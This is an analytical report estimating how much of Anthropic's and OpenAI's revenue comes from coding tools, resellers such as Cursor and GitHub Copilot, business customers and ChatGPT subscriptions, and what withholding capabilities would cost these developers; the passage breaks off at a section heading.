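Kedrosky (2026), in *Post-Noise Notes on the Anthropic S-1*, links Anthropic's slower growth to the end of what he calls the coding era. That may be premature, because Ramp's data cover all AI spending, and prices fell during the same months, so companies could have been getting more coding done for the same money. Still, if the biggest spenders have plateaued, restraint would cost less than Anthropic's past results suggest, because the revenue at stake would grow more slowly.

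### How much of Anthropic's revenue depends on coding

In February 2026, Claude Code accounted for $2.5 billion, or about 18 percent, of Anthropic's $14 billion revenue run-rate. Constellation Research's *Anthropic's Claude Code revenue doubled since Jan. 1* also reports the $14 billion total.

A much higher estimate for Claude Code, 50 to 60 percent of Anthropic's revenue, also circulates without a clear source. It can't have been right in February, when it would have meant a run-rate of $7 billion to $8.4 billion, about three times what Anthropic announced. For it to be right by the end of October, Claude Code would have needed a run-rate of at least $40 billion and at least 57 percent of the revenue Anthropic added after February, compared with about a quarter in the weeks before. That is possible, but nothing Anthropic has published supports it.

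The claim may have started as a different statistic. PitchBook credits Claude Code with 54 percent of enterprise coding, and InterCapital gives a range of 42 to 54 percent. Those numbers match 2025 surveys in which Menlo Ventures, an investor in Anthropic, estimated Anthropic's share of what businesses spend on AI models for coding. A company could have 54 percent of that market and still earn most of its money from something else. Someone may also have misremembered Anthropic's statement that businesses provide more than half of Claude Code's revenue.

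However, 50 to 60 percent is plausible as an estimate of coding's capability share, because that share also includes coding in ordinary chats and through the API, which toolmakers such as Cursor use. In 2025, two unnamed customers each provided 12 percent of Anthropic's revenue. If both sold coding tools, the coding revenue from those two customers alone exceeded Claude Code's revenue that year.

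Anthropic's usage data give some idea of the size of this other coding revenue, though they measure use rather than revenue. In the company's September 2025 *Economic Index* report, computer and mathematical tasks, which are mostly programming, made up 36 percent of sampled conversations in the Claude app and 44 percent of sampled API traffic.

The table below applies the 44 percent to the $11.5 billion of run-rate revenue that Anthropic earned outside Claude Code in February 2026. The middle case assumes that a coding exchange brings in as much revenue as any other. The low case assumes it brings in half as much, which reduces coding's share of this revenue to 28 percent. The high case assumes it brings in twice as much, which raises the share to 61 percent. The table also assumes that coding accounts for 80, 90 or 100 percent of Claude Code's own revenue, since some people use it for other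 work.

| Run-rate revenue, February 2026 | Low | Middle | High |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Coding within Claude Code | $2.00 billion | $2.25 billion | $2.50 billion |
| Coding elsewhere | $3.24 billion | $5.06 billion | $7.03 billion |
| All coding | $5.24 billion | $7.31 billion | $9.53 billion |
| Share of $14 billion | 37% | 52% | 68% |

The high case seems more likely than the low one for API customers, because agents use many more tokens than other software. But the 44 percent includes some technical work that isn't programming, and is too high for chat subscriptions. The usage data were also five months old by February and are more than a year old now. Since then, Claude Code has grown, which would raise coding's share, and Anthropic has begun selling an agent for office work, which would lower it.

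A reasonable range for coding's capability share at Anthropic is 35 to 65 percent, and the best single guess is about half. That range implies $5.9 billion to $11 billion of revenue in the third quarter of 2026.

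## Cursor and GitHub Copilot: coding tools built on other companies' models

In mid-2025, Anthropic probably earned about three times as much from Cursor and GitHub Copilot combined as from its own coding tool, Claude Code. The startup Anysphere makes Cursor, and Microsoft makes GitHub Copilot. Both add an AI assistant to the program in which people write code, and both offer models from several developers. Customers can therefore switch to a rival's model without changing tools, which makes the two products useful for seeing how quickly coding revenue moves between developers.

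### Cursor's growth and sale

Anysphere launched Cursor in 2023, according to the Miami Herald's *SpaceX acquires AI unicorn Cursor in $60 billion deal*. Less than three years later, its run-rate revenue had passed $2 billion.

| Date | Annualised revenue | Basis |
| --- | --- | --- |
| January 2025 | $100 million | Press reports |
| May 2025 | $500 million | Sacra |
| November 2025 | over $1 billion | Funding announcement |
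| February 2026 | $2 billion | Leak to Bloomberg |
| June 2026 | $4 billion | Press report |
| August 14 to September 30, 2026 | about $4.6 billion | Revenue reported by SpaceX |

The November figure comes from Panto, a software vendor. The reports for January, February and June come from Silicon Canals, which cautions that no audited accounts accompanied the $2 billion figure.

The last row is the most reliable. SpaceX completed its purchase of Cursor on August 14 and told the US markets regulator that Cursor had contributed $608 million of revenue by the end of September, according to 凤凰网's *Cursor更名Grok Build* (2026), a Chinese-language report. Over 48 days, that comes to about $4.6 billion a year. If the June figure was right, growth had slowed to about 15 percent in roughly three months, whereas revenue had doubled in the three months to February. (The comparison is rough, because it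 sets a leaked run-rate against recognised revenue.)

More than 50,000 engineering teams use Cursor, and large companies provide about 60 percent of its revenue, according to Sacra. *The Cursor Effect* (analystuttam, 2026) puts the number of paying customers at over one million. At a $4 billion run-rate, a million customers would pay an average of more than $300 a month, many times the price of the standard $20 plan. Either companies spend heavily on top of their subscriptions or the customer count is out of date.

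SpaceX, which owns the AI developer xAI, began working with Cursor on coding models in April 2026. It agreed to either buy Cursor for $60 billion by the end of the year or pay $10 billion for the collaboration. On June 16, it announced that it would buy the company with shares (SiliconANGLE (2026)). The price was about 15 times Cursor's run-rate revenue that month. The Decoder's *SpaceX bets $60 billion on Cursor to catch OpenAI and Anthropic* reports that xAI had fallen behind in coding and lost dozens of staff, while Cursor needed access to more chips.

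On November 30, SpaceX renamed Cursor to Grok Build, after xAI's Grok models (Bonifacic, 2026, *Cursor has been officially Grok-ified*). This section uses the older name because nearly all the evidence about the product predates the change.

### GitHub Copilot's users and revenue

Microsoft publishes more about how many people use GitHub Copilot than about what they pay. In its July earnings call, Microsoft (2026) reported 50 million users in total. It had earlier reported 4.7 million paid subscribers, up 75 percent from a year before, according to TechSpot's *Satya Nadella argues that Microsoft's AI bet is paying off*, so most users are probably on the free version.

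The main paid plans cost between $10 and $39 a month. At those prices, 4.7 million subscribers would bring in between $560 million and $2.2 billion a year, depending on the mix of plans. Revenue has grown since, but it's hard to tell by how much. Microsoft said in July that Copilot revenue had "accelerated over 60% quarter-over-quarter", which could mean that revenue rose by 60 percent in three months or that its growth rate rose by that much.

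Microsoft again gave no dollar amount for GitHub Copilot's revenue on its October call (*Q1 FY2027 · Earnings Call Transcript*, 2026), but it credited Copilot with helping its business software subscriptions beat expectations. Cursor's revenue is therefore much better documented, although Copilot has far more users.

### One light user and one heavy user

The makers of these coding tools traditionally charge users a flat monthly fee but pay for model use by the token, so they make money on light users and lose money on heavy users.

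Two hypothetical programmers each pay $20 a month, the price of Cursor's Pro plan in Sulat's article *Cursor just hit $2 billion ARR in 26 months*. The light user asks five questions each working day and gives the agent two bugs to fix over the month. The heavy user asks ten questions and gives it three bugs each working day. The table uses the costs worked out earlier for Claude Fable 5.2, 2.4 cents per question and $3.84 per bug fix, and assumes 20 working days in a month.

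| | Light user | Heavy user |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Questions | 100, costing $2.40 | 200, costing $4.80 |
| Bug fixes | 2, costing $7.68 | 60, costing $230.40 |
| Total paid to the model developer | $10.08 | $235.20 |
| Subscription | $20.00 | $20.00 |
| Left for the tool's maker | $9.92 | –$215.20 |

The profit from about 22 light users covers the loss on one heavy user. The tool's maker can't count on that ratio lasting, because agents have turned many light users into heavy ones and a flat price attracts the customers who cost the most to serve.

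A model developer selling its own coding agent has lower costs because it pays for the computing but not for another company's profit. If the computing behind $1 of tokens costs the developer 40 cents (an invented figure), the heavy user costs it $94 instead of $235. It could sell that person a $100 plan and make $6, while a reseller charging the same price would lose $135.

### Metered prices and in-house models

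Cursor changed its pricing in June 2025. Its $20 plan had included 500 fast requests a month, regardless of how many tokens each one used. After the change, the plan included $20 of model use at API prices. Some customers ran up unexpected charges, and in July the company apologised and offered refunds.

GitHub kept counting requests for another year. GitHub (2026) acknowledged that by April 2026, a quick question and a coding session lasting several hours could cost the user the same amount. It also found that a handful of requests often cost it more than the customer's monthly fee. On April 20 it stopped accepting new subscribers to its paid individual plans, according to The Next Web's *GitHub freezes new Copilot sign-ups as agentic AI breaks the economics*. GitHub began charging by use on June 1 and started to reopen sign-ups later that month.

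Each GitHub plan now includes credits equal to its price, so a $10 subscriber gets $10 of model use at the model's listed API rate and can pay for more. Under a similar plan at $20, the heavy user in the example would pay $235.20 instead of $20. The tool's maker would no longer lose money on that user, but it would make a profit only if it had negotiated a discount on the API rate. Otherwise, its profit would have to come from credits that customers don't use, and GitHub lets employers pool credits among staff, which leaves fewer unused.

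Usage has kept growing under the new prices. By October, agents on GitHub were using more than twice as many credits as when metered billing began. That increase overstates the growth in what customers pay, because some of those credits come with the subscription, and GitHub gave business customers extra credits from June to August.

The other way to cut costs is to replace the expensive model. Cursor released its own coding model, Composer, in October 2025. If such a model did the same work for a fifth of the price, the heavy user in the example would cost $47 a month, and the profit from three light users would cover the loss on two heavy ones. Sacra credits Composer and cheaper models with bringing Cursor to a slight gross profit by April 2026. Cursor was then still losing money on individual programmers but making money on large companies.

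Microsoft has done the same with a small coding model, MAI-Code-1-Flash, which 3 million people used in GitHub Copilot in the month before the October call. Microsoft aims to match leading models within three to six months of their release, at a fraction of the training cost. A toolmaker that can do this has less reason to pay Anthropic or OpenAI for routine work, and will probably save their models for the hardest tasks. Frontier developers' remaining revenue from these tools then depends increasingly on abilities that cheaper models lack, which are also the abilities that advocates of restraint are most likely to want to limit.

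### Anthropic's two largest customers

In August 2025, VentureBeat reported that Cursor and GitHub Copilot accounted for about $1.2 billion, or 30 percent, of Anthropic's run-rate revenue when the total was $4 billion. *Anthropic's Platform Dilemma* (Cuofano, 2025) put the figure at $1.4 billion. The two tools' share of API revenue must have been higher than their share of total revenue, since the $4 billion included subscriptions.

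The prospectus later supported the amount but did not name the two customers, which each accounted for 12 percent of 2025 revenue and together paid about $1.1 billion. QbitAI's *Anthropic招股书，全招了* (2026), a Chinese-language article, says some investors had guessed that the two were Cursor and GitHub Copilot. PYMNTS's *Anthropic Annual Revenue Reportedly Reaches $4 Billion* gives separate support for Cursor, citing a report that listed it among Anthropic's biggest customers.

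If Cursor was one of the two, it paid Anthropic about $550 million in 2025. Interpolating between the run-rates in the table above suggests that Cursor's revenue that year was around $600 million to $650 million. More than four-fifths of that would have gone to Anthropic, before Cursor paid OpenAI, Google or its own staff. This estimate is rough, but it fits a company that was selling tokens for about what they cost.

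Anthropic began competing with Cursor and GitHub Copilot, both its customers, when it released Claude Code. In August 2025, VentureBeat put Claude Code's revenue run-rate at nearly $400 million, a third of what the two customers were thought to pay Anthropic. By February 2026, Claude Code's run-rate had passed Cursor's.

No customer exceeded 10 percent of Anthropic's revenue in the first nine months of 2026, but Cursor and GitHub may both have remained customers. Ten percent of that revenue is $3.3 billion, so either could have spent several times as much as in 2025 without exceeding the threshold. Cursor became too small relative to Anthropic to matter as much. Its run-rate in the second quarter was $4 billion or less, so even if it had paid all its revenue to Anthropic, it would have supplied less than 9 percent of Anthropic's revenue that quarter.

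Anthropic overcame its dependence on its resellers without giving them up, because the rest of its business, including Claude Code, grew faster than its sales to them.

### How quickly customers switch models

The clearest case of switching came in August 2025, when OpenAI released GPT-5. Sacra's *Anthropic's ChatGPT* reports that Cursor and JetBrains, another maker of programming tools, immediately made it their default model in place of Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4. GPT-5 scored 74.9 percent on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing real software problems, compared with 72.7 percent for Claude Sonnet 4. It also cost less than half as much to run on average.

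Anthropic's revenue rose by 76 percent that quarter and 48 percent in the next, which is not what we would expect if coding revenue simply followed the best model. Many programmers may have kept choosing Claude over the default model. Growth in Claude Code could also have hidden a loss of sales through Cursor. We can't separate these explanations from the public figures.

A similar pattern appeared in July 2026, after OpenAI released GPT-5.6. OpenAI's annualised revenue rose by 35 percent in less than a quarter, to over $40 billion, according to a Financial Times report summarised in Willison (2026), in *Anthropic’s best AI model struggles to attract users as cheaper tools thrive*. But Anthropic's had also risen, from $47 billion in May to $65 billion in July. A strong release brought in new spending quickly, with no sign that the money had come out of a rival's existing sales. (These totals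 cover all products, so they are only indirect evidence about coding.)

Individual programmers seem to switch coding tools more readily than companies do. By March 2026, individuals had been leaving Cursor for Claude Code and other tools, while its corporate customers mostly stayed, according to Bloomberg reporting summarised by TechBriefly (2026). Cursor's metered prices may have contributed, since heavy users could get far more from Anthropic for a flat fee. Employers have contracts, security reviews and trained staff to consider, and may mind the price less.

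Companies are also slow to change model developers. In a 2025 Menlo Ventures survey of 150 technical leaders, 66 percent had upgraded to a newer model from their existing provider instead of switching, VentureBeat reported. The survey also found that businesses adopt new models within weeks of release, so they do respond to better models, but mostly when their existing provider releases them. The survey is old by the standards of this market.

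Toolmakers can switch customers between models faster than the customers would switch themselves. When GitHub restricted its plans in April 2026, it removed Anthropic's Opus models from the $10 plan because of cost. Subscribers who preferred Opus had to buy a more expensive plan or use something else. GitHub's software can also choose the model for them automatically. Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, told investors in July that in the company's new system "every model is substitutable".

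A model developer can also cut off a coding tool. In August 2026, OpenAI announced that it would end Cursor's access to its models on November 12. It has since extended access without giving a new end date, according to AlternativeTo's *SpaceX rebrands Cursor as Grok Build* (2026). If the cutoff had gone ahead, it would have shown how many programmers would leave Cursor to keep using OpenAI's models and how many would stay and pick a different model.

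These cases suggest that if one developer held back a capability, it would start losing revenue quickly, but the full loss would take time. Individuals and tools that choose models automatically could switch to a rival within days, while large companies would probably wait to see whether their supplier caught up. The programmers who switched would still have the capability, so the developer would lose revenue without keeping the capability out of use.

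## OpenAI's shift towards business customers and coding

Until the summer of 2026, OpenAI earned most of its money from individual ChatGPT users. Businesses now bring in about half, and Sarah Friar, the company's finance chief, credits coding products for part of the change. OpenAI has not published a prospectus, so its figures come from leaked accounts, documents shown to investors and remarks by executives.

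### Revenue and losses since 2024

| Period | Revenue | Operating loss | Basis |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2024 | $3.7 billion | $8.78 billion | Leaked accounts |
| 2025 | $13.07 billion | $20.92 billion | Leaked accounts |
| Q1 2026 | about $5.7 billion | | Calculated from second-quarter growth |
| Q2 2026 | $6.7 billion | $10.1 billion (adjusted) | Press reports |
| Q3 2026 | $10 billion | $10.9 billion (adjusted) | Friar, investor documents |

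The annual figures come from the accounts that Ed Zitron published, summarised in TechSpot's *OpenAI made $13 billion in 2025 and lost $21 billion doing it*. Costs in 2025 were about $34 billion. Research and development accounted for $19.18 billion, including $10.59 billion paid to Microsoft. Sales and marketing accounted for $5.73 billion, five times as much as in 2024. The $13 billion in revenue was less than the cost of research and development alone, so investors were paying for much of that work.

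The accounts also help estimate how much OpenAI would lose financially by withholding a product. The direct cost of providing its products was $7.5 billion, or 57 cents for each dollar of revenue. If OpenAI had withheld a product with typical costs and lost $1 billion of revenue, its loss would have grown by about $430 million. The figure for coding could be very different, since agents use far more computing than chat.

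*OpenAI Q3 revenue soars nearly 50% to US$10 billion* (2026), a Bloomberg report carried by The Straits Times, relied on one unnamed person for its revenue figure for the third quarter of 2026, and OpenAI declined to comment. But Friar gave the same figure on the record, according to *OpenAI第三季度营收预计增长50%，达到100亿美元* (杨, 2026), a Chinese-language summary of Wall Street Journal reporting.

The quarterly loss figures come from investor documents that the Journal saw, according to Dina (2026), in *OpenAI revenue hits $10bn a quarter as its adjusted losses widen*. They are "adjusted" to exclude the shares OpenAI gives its staff as pay. This stock pay cost another $2.6 billion in the third quarter, according to 金融界's *OpenAI季度营收暴增近50%至百亿美元，但亏损仍在扩大* (2026), and including it brings the loss to $13.5 billion. Even on the adjusted measure, costs rose $4.1 billion between the second and third quarters,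 while revenue rose $3.3 billion.

### When businesses passed half of revenue

OpenAI's executives usually divide its revenue into consumer and business. The business category combines ChatGPT seats with API sales, so the amount from each is unclear. Older totals also differ in what they include. When OpenAI's revenue run-rate reached $10 billion in mid-2025, a spokesperson quoted by VOV World, a Vietnamese broadcaster, said the figure included consumer products, ChatGPT for businesses and the API. The figure excluded licensing revenue from Microsoft and large one-time deals.

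The division is clearer for 2026. The dollar amounts for each group below are calculated from the total and the share.

| Date | Total run-rate | Business share | Business | Consumer |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Start of 2026 | $21.4 billion | about 40% | $8.6 billion | $12.8 billion |
| March | $24 billion | over 40% | over $9.6 billion | under $14.4 billion |
| August | over $40 billion | over half | over $20 billion | about $20 billion |
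| End of September | about $50 billion | about half | about $25 billion | about $25 billion |

Muppidi cites unnamed sources for the first total in *OpenAI Tops $25 Billion in Annualized Revenue as Anthropic Narrows Gap*. OpenAI gave the March figures itself, according to Webull's *OpenAI Annualized Revenue Tops $40 Billion Ahead of $1 Trillion IPO Push*. The shares for the other dates come from Friar.

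Businesses overtook consumers because their spending grew faster, to almost three times its level at the start of the year. Consumer revenue also nearly doubled over these nine months. Advertising is still small. Landymore (2026), in *OpenAI Is Sustaining Enormous Losses*, reports that OpenAI said in August that advertising was on track to bring in $1 billion a year, about 2.5 percent of total revenue at the time.

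Friar told shareholders on August 14 that most revenue now came from business customers, according to 凤凰网's *7月环比增32%，弗莱尔称OpenAI企业业务收入已超消费者业务* (2026). OpenAI had not expected business revenue to match consumer revenue until the end of the year. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, also said on November 4 that businesses provided the majority, but on November 10 Friar described the split as half and half.

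These statements are easier to reconcile than they look. Friar also said in November that business revenue had doubled from the second quarter to the third, and that consumer revenue had risen by 20 percent. Only one division of the second quarter's $6.7 billion fits those growth rates and a third-quarter total of $10 billion:

| | Second quarter | Growth | Third quarter |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
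| Business | $2.45 billion | 100% | $4.9 billion |
| Consumer | $4.25 billion | 20% | $5.1 billion |
| Total | $6.7 billion | 49% | $10 billion |

By this calculation, businesses provided 49 percent of revenue over the whole third quarter, or 53 percent if "doubled" was rounded up from growth of 90 percent. Friar's "half and half" and Brockman's "majority" are therefore both consistent with the rounded figures.

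Both could also be exactly right. Business revenue was growing faster than consumer revenue, so in a quarter when revenue was split evenly overall, the business share would have started below half and ended above it.

The July growth figures help narrow down the date, although reports of them disagree. 凤凰网's August article says business revenue rose by 32 percent in July and consumer revenue by 20 percent. 杨's *OpenAI企业业务“势头强劲”， CFO：7月环比增长32%* gives the same business figure but says the 20 percent was OpenAI's total growth. The second version fits better, because consumer revenue grew by just 20 percent over the whole quarter. If it had risen that much in July alone, it must have been flat for the rest of the quarter.

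If total revenue rose by 20 percent and business revenue by 32 percent from June to July, a business share of 45 percent in June would have become just under 50 percent in July. Business revenue therefore probably passed half of the monthly total in July or August. Reports that date this to August or to the third quarter describe the same event, and the November statements only repeated it.

### How $70 billion became $50 billion

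On September 29, Mills (2026) reported in *Scoop* that OpenAI's run-rate had reached almost $70 billion, citing unnamed people familiar with its finances. Less than two weeks later, the Financial Times reported from documents shared with OpenAI's backers that the run-rate at the end of September was close to $50 billion, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *OpenAI revenue gap sparks fresh scrutiny of AI valuations*. KSL's *OpenAI's September annualized revenue nears $50 billion, less than previously indicated* reports that a person familiar with the matter told Reuters this was lower than OpenAI had signalled earlier. OpenAI repeated the lower figure to investors in November.

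The quarter's revenue supports the lower figure. OpenAI's run-rate was about $30 billion at the start of July, or $2.5 billion a month. A steady rise to $50 billion, or about $4.2 billion a month, would bring in $10 billion over the quarter, which is what OpenAI reported.

A run-rate of $70 billion would mean revenue of about $5.8 billion in September. That would leave $4.2 billion of the third quarter's $10 billion for July and August together, less than OpenAI earned in an average two months of the second quarter. Revenue was rising in July, so the $70 billion and the $10 billion can't have measured the same thing.

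The difference probably has to do with Azure, Microsoft's cloud, where OpenAI reports sales net and counts only its 20 percent share, according to The Decoder. The $70 billion may have included those sales gross. Blake (2026), in *OpenAI Valuation Nears $1.4T as Revenue Hits $10B*, says the treatment of partner sales explains part of the revision. (Blake isn't a strong source, since the same article says business and consumer revenue were roughly equal early in 2026, which contradicts Friar.)

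Azure could explain the whole $20 billion gap only if customers were spending $25 billion a year on OpenAI's models there, of which OpenAI would count $5 billion. That much spending through Microsoft is possible, but it would exceed the roughly $20 billion that businesses pay for OpenAI's models through other channels.

The growth rate in Mills's article fits this explanation. Mills reported that the run-rate had risen by more than 70 percent since the start of the quarter, and a rise of that size from $30 billion gives about $51 billion. The reported growth was therefore about right even though the reported level was too high, as you would expect if the sources had counted full Azure payments at both the start and end of the quarter.

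But accounting may not explain the whole difference, because consumer subscriptions don't go through Azure. Mills's sources also said OpenAI had added more consumer revenue in the third quarter than in all of 2025. Consumer run-rate revenue grew by at least $7.3 billion in 2025, a minimum that assumes consumers provided all of OpenAI's $5.5 billion run-rate the year before. Friar's figure of 20 percent growth in the third quarter comes to only about $3.4 billion a year. The two figures may measure different periods, but counting Azure sales differently wouldn't explain the gap between them.

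The $50 billion is a net figure, so it is the better guide to what withholding a capability would cost OpenAI, but it understates the cost to Microsoft. For every $1 of Azure revenue that OpenAI gave up, Microsoft would lose $4 of sales, before any savings on computing. Microsoft also received a share of OpenAI's direct sales. The Decoder reported early in 2026 that OpenAI paid Microsoft 20 percent of its revenue and stated its total revenue before deducting that payment. On those terms, each $1 of lost direct sales would cost OpenAI 80 cents and Microsoft 20 cents.

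### What drove the growth

OpenAI's quarterly revenue rose by $3.3 billion between the second and third quarters, and business customers accounted for about three-quarters of the increase. Friar attributed the growth to OpenAI's research and its business products, and named coding, cybersecurity and Dots, a platform on which companies run AI agents. Small and medium-sized businesses also contributed. According to 杨, Friar said products for them grew more in the third quarter than in the previous six quarters combined.

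Brockman said OpenAI had been selling harder to businesses to compete with Anthropic, partly by promoting its coding agent, Codex, according to 凤凰网's *OpenAI总裁称公司大部分收入来自企业销售，预计2027年做好上市准备* (2026).

Reporters give a longer list of causes. Bloomberg credited new models, aggressive price cuts and a greater focus on agents. In August, it had attributed the rise in the run-rate to $40 billion partly to coding software, along with subscriptions and advertising. It also said demand had jumped for Codex and for ChatGPT Work, OpenAI's agent for office tasks. *OpenAI企业收入过半，2027年将做好上市准备* (吕, 2026) says Codex had attracted limited attention in the first half of the year, and links the change in the third quarter to ChatGPT Work and a new model, GPT-5.6 Sol.

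Friar and Bloomberg therefore agree that coding mattered to OpenAI's growth. However, Friar has an interest in attributing that growth to better products, and only the reporters mention the price cuts. The price cuts matter for estimating how much revenue OpenAI would lose by holding back its most advanced coding abilities, because it could keep customers who came for lower prices but not those who came for the abilities. Several new models and the price cuts arrived within a few months of each other, so it's impossible to tell from total revenue how much each contributed.

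According to 金融界, The Information reported that demand for image models, and for OpenAI's newest models in general, had also lifted API revenue. Few proposals for restraint would affect a retailer that pays OpenAI to generate product pictures.

The statements about Codex show that it grew, but not how much it earns. A comparison with Anthropic gives a rough estimate. Coding probably accounts for about half of Anthropic's revenue. If it also accounted for half of OpenAI's business revenue, it would have brought in about $2.5 billion in the third quarter, a quarter of OpenAI's total. That share is probably too high for OpenAI, because Anthropic built much of its business on programmers. If coding accounted for a quarter of OpenAI's business revenue instead, it would have brought in about $1.2 billion, or 12 percent of the total.

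Both estimates leave out programmers who use Codex through a personal ChatGPT plan, whose payments OpenAI counts as consumer revenue. If those programmers paid $500 million in the quarter (an invented figure), including them would raise coding's share by five percentage points. Some of the 20 percent growth in consumer revenue may also have come from coding.

Cybersecurity is the most sensitive item on Friar's list. In November OpenAI began offering GPT-6 Cyber, whose hacking ability it rates as "Critical", to vetted customers only, according to a headline on GameBusiness.jp's *OpenAI、四半期売上高が初の100億ドル突破、年換算500億ドルに。企業向けAIが牽引* (2026). The model wrote working attacks on Linux more than five times as often as its predecessor. It arrived too late to affect third-quarter revenue, but Friar, the finance chief, was already naming cybersecurity as a source of growth. OpenAI therefore has a commercial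 reason to keep developing an ability it considers dangerous enough to restrict.

### Moving effort towards coding and business

OpenAI has also dropped products that didn't fit its new direction. TechSpot reports that it shut down Sora, its video-generation model, earlier in 2026. Around the same time, its leaders signalled a tighter focus on core products, particularly those for developers and business users.

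OpenAI appears to be choosing which capabilities to build based on revenue, but cost could also explain the Sora shutdown. TechSpot attributes the shutdown to the expense of building and running AI. If Sora cost more to run than it earned, OpenAI had a reason to close it whether or not programmers were buying Codex.

The two explanations overlap, because computing capacity used to generate videos can't also run coding agents. Knowing where Sora's capacity went would help to separate them. If OpenAI gave it to Codex, the decision was at least partly about coding. If OpenAI instead bought less capacity than it had planned, the decision was mainly about saving money.

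OpenAI turned towards businesses when they still provided only about 40 percent of its revenue, as of March, so it wasn't just following its own sales. It could also see where revenue was growing from the results of Anthropic, whose revenue more than doubled in each of the first two quarters and passed OpenAI's for the first time in the second. Blake quotes Brockman as calling the first half of the year "pretty rough".

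Anthropic's success with coding agents seems to have pushed OpenAI to put more effort into building and selling its own, so restraint by one company can also affect its competitors. If Anthropic had held its agents back in 2025, OpenAI might have felt less pressure to follow, although it already had Codex and could have found the same customers by itself. By late 2026, holding them back would have much less effect on OpenAI, which now earns enough from businesses to have its own reasons to continue.

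Investors add to the pressure. In November, after postponing a public listing until 2027, OpenAI was raising money at a valuation of $1.25 trillion, or 25 times its annual revenue run-rate of $50 billion. It still spends about $2 for every $1 it earns, so it depends on investors expecting it to grow. Business customers provided most of its growth in the third quarter. Giving up a product that businesses were rapidly adopting could make it harder for OpenAI to raise money, even if the product's current sales were small.

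Consumers still bring in about half of OpenAI's revenue. The company began showing advertisements in ChatGPT in February, and by November it had 1.2 billion weekly ChatGPT users and more than 100 million paying subscribers, about twice as many subscribers as in March. OpenAI therefore has strong reasons to keep improving ordinary chat, and it would keep much of its income if it limited some business products.

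In 杨's account of the November remarks, Friar also attributed the slow start partly to OpenAI's contract with Microsoft, which had restricted sales through other clouds. Friar said Anthropic had shown how valuable those sales could be. Anthropic gets nearly half its revenue through cloud marketplaces. With the restrictions easing, Friar expects the other clouds to become a strong source of growth in 2027. Some of that growth would come from customers who could have used the same models earlier if their usual cloud supplier had sold them.

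## What consumers pay for: ChatGPT and Gemini subscriptions and advertising

ChatGPT has about 1.2 billion weekly users, and roughly one in twelve pays for it. Subscriptions bring in nearly all of OpenAI's consumer revenue, which was about $5.1 billion in the third quarter of 2026. How much of this revenue a developer would lose by withholding capabilities depends on what subscribers are paying for. It could withhold its most advanced coding or hacking abilities and still help people with recipes and cover letters.

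### How many people pay

OpenAI said on December 2, 2026 that ChatGPT had more than 100 million paying subscribers, according to *ChatGPT Passes 100 Million Paying Subscribers as OpenAI Rolls Out Dots Worldwide* (Faisal, 2026). That is about 70 percent more than in February, counting business users in both totals. OpenAI reported 50 million subscribers in February, but Faisal notes that this figure excluded business plans, and Search Engine Land reported that OpenAI also had more than 9 million paying business users at the time.

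| Date | Weekly users | Paying users | Share who pay |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| July 2025 | about 700 million | about 35 million | 5% |
| February 2026 | over 900 million | over 59 million | about 7% |
| December 2026 | about 1.2 billion | over 100 million | about 8% |

The July 2025 figures come from Reuters' *OpenAI projects 220 million paying ChatGPT users by 2030, The Information Reports* (2025) and cover only the Plus and Pro plans. At the time, OpenAI expected 8.5 percent of its weekly users to pay by 2030. It has nearly reached that share four years early, although the forecast was for 2.6 billion weekly users.

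In October 2025, Deutsche Bank analysts wrote that OpenAI might be struggling to recruit new subscribers, based on payments in five European countries (Fortune, 2025). Subscriptions have grown since then, which suggests that the problem was temporary or mostly European.

### How much each user brings in

Advertising probably brought in about $250 million of the $5.1 billion, which leaves about $1.6 billion a month from subscriptions. If all 100 million subscribers were consumers, they would pay an average of $16 a month. The true average must be higher because some subscribers are business users and there were fewer subscribers in the summer than in December.

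OpenAI had expected a much lower average. At the start of 2026, it forecast that 112 million people would subscribe to its Go plan by the end of the year, according to The Information. Go costs $8 a month in the US and about $5 in countries such as India. OpenAI expected the $20 Plus plan to shrink to about 9 million subscribers, from 44 million in 2025, according to Ed Zitron's newsletter, Where's Your Ed At. It expected Pro, which then cost $200, to stay below 1 percent of all subscribers. Even at US prices, these subscribers would pay at most about $11 a month on average. OpenAI therefore seems to have kept many more Plus subscribers than it expected, or sold many more Pro plans.

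The table shows two ways that 80 million consumers could bring in $1.6 billion a month. Both mixes and the average prices for Go and Pro are invented.

| Plan | Average monthly price | Subscribers, more on Go | Monthly revenue | Subscribers, more on Plus | Monthly revenue |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Go | $6 | 30 million | $180 million | 10 million | $60 million |
| Plus | $20 | 46 million | $920 million | 68.5 million | $1,370 million |
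| Pro | $130 | 4 million | $520 million | 1.5 million | $195 million |

In the first mix, the 5 percent of subscribers on a Pro plan provide 32 percent of the revenue. In the second, the 2 percent on a Pro plan provide 12 percent. Both mixes are consistent with the subscriber total that OpenAI publishes.

ChatGPT was earning $2 billion a year from advertising before the 2026 holiday season, or about $1.80 for each of its 1.1 billion free users. A Plus subscriber pays $240 a year, about 130 times as much. If a new restriction drove away 10 million free users, OpenAI would lose about $18 million a year, compared with $2.4 billion if it drove away 10 million Plus subscribers.

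### Gemini and Claude

Google's Gemini has the second-largest audience of the three in the US. The research firm Emarketer forecast that 36.6 percent of US internet users would use ChatGPT in 2026, 27.4 percent Gemini and 5.4 percent Claude, according to MediaPost's *Anthropic Files Draft IPO Registration*. Worldwide, Gemini already had 650 million monthly users in the third quarter of 2025, according to iTiger's *OpenAI Projects 220M Paid ChatGPT Users by 2030*. (Monthly counts run higher than weekly ones, because they include people who open the app only once or twice a month.)

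Gemini's subscription revenue is much harder to estimate than its audience because Google bundles Gemini with other services. In 2025, Google's AI Pro plan cost $20 a month and included two terabytes of online storage, which Google also sold separately for $10. A customer who wanted the storage anyway was therefore paying $10 extra for Gemini, and Google could have kept the other $10 without offering Gemini's best features. Google's subscriber count doesn't isolate Gemini either, because the 300 million paid subscriptions it reported in late 2025 included YouTube Premium.

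Claude earns far more than its small audience would suggest. It reaches only about one-seventh as many Americans as ChatGPT, and an Emarketer analyst told MediaPost that it was "just not competitive as a consumer AI platform". Anthropic's subscriptions brought in about $770 million a month in the first nine months of 2026, roughly half of what OpenAI earned from consumers in the second and third quarters. Anthropic's figure includes seats that businesses buy, so it overstates consumer revenue. Even so, Claude's subscribers must pay more on average than ChatGPT's, or a larger share of its users must subscribe. The most likely reason is Claude Code, which comes with every paid plan.

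### What people use ChatGPT for

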